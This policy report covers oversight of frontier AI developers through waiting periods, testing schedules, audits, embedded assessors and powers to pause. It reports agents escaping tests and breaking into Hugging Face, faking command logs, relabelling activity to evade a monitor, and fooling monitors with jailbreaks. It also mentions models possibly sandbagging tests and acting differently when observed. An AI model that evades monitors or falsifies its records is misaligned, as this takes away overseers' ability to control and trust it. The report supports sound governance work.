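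The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as a best guess, that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The project worries that developers get to use new models before the public does. Under this rule, the public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

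| Proposal | Length of the wait | What the developer may not do during it |
|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to improve future models |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | As in Amodei's proposal |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months after training | Use the model for AI research |

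A 10- or 14-day wait is too short for the four weeks of testing that the EU's Code treats as appropriate, but it would be a large improvement on a 24-hour review. Sixty days would allow a full round of tests, a correction and a second round.

### Objections to a wait

Some critics think a wait would achieve too little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

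Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Both estimates depend on the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent evidence. They also measure only how much a wait would slow progress. A wait that lets evaluators find a dangerous fault succeeds as a testing rule even if it hardly changes when superintelligence arrives.

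The opposite complaint is that the drawbacks of waiting are too great. Companies would lose weeks of work from their best model, and so would their safety researchers unless the rule exempted them. Evaluators might also miss faults that appear only in ordinary use, as many of Mythos Preview's faults did. The AI Futures Project accepts that internal use can help a company judge whether a model is safe, but would prefer that use to begin with less sensitive work than AI research. Such limited use could be a sensible second stage after a short wait.

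Competition makes a voluntary wait hard to sustain. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it reasoned that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace. A law that bound every American developer would solve the problem within the United States but not with China. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If the gap in research ability is similar, a nine-month lag could leave American researchers with weaker tools than those anyone abroad could download, though a lag of 60 to 90 days probably would not.

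The AI Futures Project replies that slower progress in America would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or distil (use as a source of training data). But its plan would probably make each new model public before the developer could use it for research. The project concedes elsewhere that competitors can distil public models or use them in their own research, and it suggests blocking both uses, as Anthropic has started trying to do. Unless the blocking works, a nine-month lag could help foreign rivals more than the project expects.

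A company could also evade the rule. A hash proves which weights the developer had on the filing date, but not that staff didn't use them afterwards, so the auditor also needs usage records. Staff could describe useful work as safety testing, since a test of coding ability can produce working code. Auditors could reduce the incentive to do this by requiring the company to keep test output out of its products and training data.

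A developer might also claim that a new model isn't capable enough to require a wait. Under annawang's rule, the developer would face a penalty if this claim turned out to be wrong. The developer could train the model to do badly on the relevant tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks. None of these precautions would stop a company from giving an older, permitted model better scaffolding and a larger token budget.

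Another problem with Amodei's version and the nine-month lag is that auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. For years, Anthropic has used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to learn to make this distinction with some practice. A ban on all internal use except testing would be easier to check but would burden the company more.

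Finally, a waiting period delays a checkpoint's use without requiring it to pass any tests. If tests go badly on the ninth day of a ten-day wait, someone needs the power to keep the checkpoint out of use, and Lifland and Amodei both want the government to have that power. The rule also permits safety testing from the first day, so it relies on a secure test environment.

### One model over 300 days

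Suppose a company finishes a model's main training on day 0. Its staff start using the model on day 10. The company finishes testing on day 50 and releases the model on day 60. On day 150 it adds a tool that lets the model control a user's computer, and on day 300 it retires the model. A day counts as untested if people are using the model in a form that nobody has finished testing.

If the only test is at release, staff use an untested model for 40 days (day 10 to day 50), and everyone uses an untested combination of model and tool for another 150 (day 150 to day 300). In total, 190 of the 290 days of use are untested.

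| Schedule | Untested days before release | Untested days with the new tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release test only | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Release test, plus tests on days 90, 180 and 270 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Tests before internal use and before the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the developer calls the tool immaterial and skips its test | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| The same failure, with tests on days 90, 180 and 270 as a backup | 0 | 30 | 30 |

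Of the three calendar tests, only the one on day 180 reduces the total, because the model has not changed since its last test on the other two dates. The two event-based tests bring the total to zero with less work, but only if both triggers operate. If the developer denies that the tool is a material change, the total rises to 150 days. The calendar tests would then limit it to 30 days, which is a good reason to keep them even though two of the three seem wasted.

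The length of a waiting period also matters in this example. If the developer files the model's hash on day 0, a 10-day wait changes nothing because it ends on the day staff planned to start using the model. A 14-day ban on internal use reduces the 40 untested days only to 36, unless the company also tests faster. A 60-day ban eliminates all 40, and staff and the public get the model on the same day. With a nine-month lag, the company's researchers could not use the model for AI research until about day 270, seven months after the public got it.

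These totals assume that the calendar tests produce results on the day they start. If the tests took four weeks, the one from day 180 would end on day 208, and the 70 untested days would become 98. The table also omits a delay in the schedule with no untested days. If the full tests still took until day 50, staff would have to start 40 days later than planned.

A count of untested days treats every day equally, even though far more people may be exposed on some days than on others. If 2,000 staff have access before release and 10 million users have it afterwards, the 40 days before release amount to 80,000 person-days, and the 150 days with the tool amount to 1.5 billion. By that measure, an evaluator with time for only one extra test should test the tool. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of theft or sabotage, which depends more on the model's access to the company's systems.

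A model can still be unsafe on a tested day, because evaluators can miss things and their results can go out of date. The example assumes that nothing else changes: the developer makes no unannounced updates, outsiders build no better scaffolding and the weights stay fixed. It also starts counting on day 10, which leaves out training and the tests themselves. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so even the schedule with no untested days might not have prevented the break-in.

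## Arranging oversight between tests

Every testing schedule leaves gaps in which agents may escape from a training run or staff may give a model permissions that nobody reviews. To find such problems, overseers have to examine the company as well as its models. They can start with the company's own reports. The most intrusive option is to station inspectors in its offices.

### Overseeing the company as a whole

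Under entity-based oversight, a regulator supervises a developer's training, security, internal use and management, whether or not the developer is about to release anything. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They proposed selecting companies by a characteristic such as their spending on AI research and development, instead of by the computing power used to train one model. This criterion works even if a company's models change every five hours or are never released.

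California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by requiring a company's safety framework to also cover models that only its employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

One objection is that a duty covering a whole company can be vague. A developer can prepare for a test of hacking ability but may not know what would satisfy an official judging its general safety practices. The regulator can reduce this problem by naming the systems it will examine, such as the monitors on internal agents.

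Supervision is also expensive, because the company has to answer questions all year and the regulator has to hire specialists whom the companies also want. A size threshold limits the expense but may exempt a small company with a dangerous model. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could avoid them. A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small team that cheaply fine-tunes published weights. Regulators still need rules based on what a model can do.

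### Reports from the company

Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designed a single standard for internal-use reports to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. A report would describe the developer's safeguards and the remaining risk, with indicators for each kind of threat. It could generally be limited to the most capable or riskiest internal model. Indicators of insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

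Officials can learn from these reports what a model may do inside the company and why the company thinks that is safe. They can check the reports by asking for the underlying records and comparing one report with the next. But the company decides which model is riskiest and how to present the evidence. When Anthropic told the public in its August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, METR suggested that giving the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa.

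Monitoring can also have gaps that an accurate figure doesn't show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, notes that OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic was unmonitored. Yet OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the July break-in. An official should therefore ask which activities the figure leaves out.

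Incident reports give evidence of failures that have happened. Investigators can check the reports against the company's logs and the accounts of anyone affected, but logs can be incomplete or false. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity in the July break-in was missing from the records. Agents had also learned to fake the record of their commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed.

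Incident-reporting rules can easily leave out near misses. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In August 2026, news came out that a Meta model had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment and compromised another company's systems. If the model had reached the internet without compromising anything, the fault in the environment would have been just as serious, but a rule based on harm might not have required a report.

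Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. They will form such a loop only if officials read them, ask questions and get answers.

### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees may know about a problem that no report mentions. An employee may see only part of it or be mistaken, so an investigator still has to compare their account with records and other witnesses. Legal protection matters because staff who fear for their jobs may say nothing. SB 53 protects some employees, but legislators removed its protection for contractors before it passed.

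A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to distinguish reporting a concern from mishandling confidential information. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

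The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had described the problem as the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites the dismissals as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is arguing from one side of the dispute.

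Public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI had good reason to enforce its policies or punished people for helping an outside evaluator. Either way, colleagues who can't tell what is allowed will probably say less to evaluators. A developer can reduce this effect by stating in writing which evaluators staff may talk to and what they may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone for a conversation within those rules. Staff also need a protected route to a regulator in case the company's own rules are the problem.

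### Independent audits

An auditor checks whether a company follows its policies and whether its controls work. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to decide who will assure the board that their risk management is adequate.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who report directly to the board, as internal auditors do in banks and listed companies. They could examine the models, the surrounding systems (such as access controls and monitors), and how people make decisions. Findings about models go out of date fastest. The paper cites an average of about 110 days between major releases, so three new models could appear between yearly audits. Findings about who has authority to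 stop a release usually last longer.

In-house auditors can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but their independence is easier to doubt. An outside firm is more independent, though the company may be reluctant to show it everything. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists.

Auditors can use logs, interviews and a sample of real decisions to check whether a company follows its policy. The audit will still mean little if the policy is weak. An auditor who reads only documents may also confirm that a monitor exists without finding out that some agents can avoid it.

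### What embedded assessors can find

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors internal agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could change one setting to alter the label and avoid the monitor. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

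A bug had also left subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, entirely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Even when a monitor was running, simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the monitor's instructions) reliably fooled it.

Embedded assessors can also examine a model during training. Over part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model openly mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop mentioning this but still behave differently when tested, so a check of the final version could miss the change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July incident, which arose well before any final version, as a reason to give outsiders this early access. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to do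 this kind of work, but OpenAI's own findings about the training run support the conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues organise the design of an assessment around seven questions.

| Question | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend |
| How should they gather evidence? | With the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work |
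| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they look more closely? | After a serious incident or material change |
| What terms should they agree? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection, all settled in advance |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should deal with serious findings? | A named senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body |

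They would let developers redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have assessors state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would also publish which recommendations they accept, with a timetable for those, and why they reject the rest.

Companies have reasons to hesitate, since an assessor may overhear trade secrets and a court may demand the assessor's records. A federal court, for example, made Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this legal risk by refusing them. One proposed remedy is a right to withdraw before publication, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it would allow a company to suppress bad findings.

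The work also takes a lot of time and computing power. The outside investigators of the July break-in needed six days on site instead of the planned two, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A permanent on-site team could avoid some of the delay because it would already know the systems and have permission to use them.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

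Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

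OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each with a defined task.

| Assessor and host | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
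| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | METR can publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, but mainly advice for OpenAI's researchers |

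The limit on what Transluce can publish matters most for the discrete-release assumption. The nonprofit will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its public report will therefore leave out the model that a release test is most likely to miss. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

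Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

Conversations with staff are another weak point. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on an approved list can contact the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The publication rule protects readers from rumours, but an employee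 with a complaint about management could hardly speak in confidence under these terms.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale criticised the assessors' narrow scope and pointed out that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. On these terms, the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but it gives outsiders information they did not have before.

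OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, as long as the delay has a fixed end date and the regulator learns of the flaw immediately. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company skipped a test.

Anthropic's arrangement has better terms, but its results so far are hard to judge. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, but METR began that work in August, before the October terms, so future reports under those terms may be fuller. Outsiders can judge the arrangement by comparing what METR can publish over the next year with what it could publish before.

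Independence also depends on money. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and conceded that there is no settled way to fund independent work. If all large developers paid into a common fund run by somebody else, it would be harder for one company to reward a favourable report.

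### How far the comparison with inspectors holds

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Both spend long periods on site and learn how the company works. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, has a continuous presence at banks with over $500 billion in assets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

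The law requires nuclear plants and banks to admit their inspectors, whereas AI companies admit METR by choice. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The current terms, which Anthropic announced a month after Gyges wrote this, give it no veto over METR's reports, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement. METR can publish criticism or resign in protest, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run.

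Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to accept the company's assumptions. These ties don't prove that METR has softened a finding, and disclosing them counts in its favour.

Nuclear and bank supervisors face the same danger, and they reduce it by rotating inspectors and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. Some senior bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Rotation is harder in AI because few people have the skills and each newcomer must learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's co-workers based elsewhere could periodically review its findings.

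Government inspectors could go further than voluntary assessors. With a legal right to enter, question staff and copy records, they could find out whether a company had hidden a model or ignored a warning. They could also arrive unannounced, as food and drug inspectors do, and see how the company works on an ordinary day. A separate office should check a sample of the inspectors' work for problems they missed or excused.

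Inspectors can still fail if they lack expertise, money or the will to act. The American government's testing centre could not pay for many permanent teams from its present budget. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Inspectors therefore need both the power to identify problems and a duty to follow them up.

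### Checking reports in California

California's SB 53 relies on an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law lacks the verification.

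*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report published a year after the law passed, advises California on how to carry it out. It recommends that the state strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also highlights early choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies it covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

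If a company states in a quarterly summary that no internal model evaded its oversight, an official could ask what share of agent activity the monitors covered, compare the answer with incident and employee reports, and ask an outside evaluator to test a sample. Without these checks, the summary may show only that the company met its reporting deadline. If the company refuses to provide the records needed for these checks, the official should treat the statement as unverified.

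Finding people to do this work will be hard, and many of them move between government, research groups and the companies. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the California office that receives these summaries, another Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, OpenAI. Banning everyone with industry experience would leave the state with little expertise, so it needs clear rules on disclosure and later employment.

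### Who can stop a company after a bad finding

A finding protects people only if somebody has the authority to act on it. METR's report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a flaw. Anthropic did act quickly, but a regulator can't assume that a company will always do so, especially when fixing the flaw would interrupt an expensive training run.

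A developer should therefore settle the response before the assessment begins. The agreement could allocate powers like this:

| Finding | Immediate action | Who can order it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can avoid monitoring | Suspend the affected agents | Security employee on duty | Outsiders confirm that the repair works |
| Agents increasingly try to escape during training | Pause the run | Security employee on duty | The senior safety employee approves better containment and changed rewards |
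| An internal model hides its actions | Restrict it to a small team and remove its access to important systems | Senior safety employee | The version in use passes new tests |
| A hosted model crosses a danger threshold | Limit its use, restore an earlier version or withdraw it | Senior safety employee, or a regulator if the company refuses | The model passes a full retest with current tools |

The person on duty must be able to pause work without first persuading the team that wants to continue. Restarting should require approval from someone more senior, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken decision to carry on. If the senior safety employee rejects a serious finding, the assessors need direct access to the board.

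OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce lets Transluce take a disagreement over access or redactions to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee could halt a model's release. That power does not clearly extend to training runs or internal use, so the committee might be unable to stop either one, even when that is what worries the assessors.

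Governments have similar gaps in their powers. The European Commission can restrict a model's market access, but this has little effect on a model its developer never sells. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, a small sum for a leading developer, and does not give officials general power to pause training. The bills in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models have not become law.

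A law meant to cover risk before release would have to let a regulator suspend a particular training run or a model's internal use, as well as its sale. A suspension could last a few days at first, with a quick appeal to a court, and be extended only if the evidence supported it. No order can recall published weights, so once they are out the regulator can only warn likely targets, help them strengthen their defences and stop the developer from publishing its next model until it has passed stricter tests.
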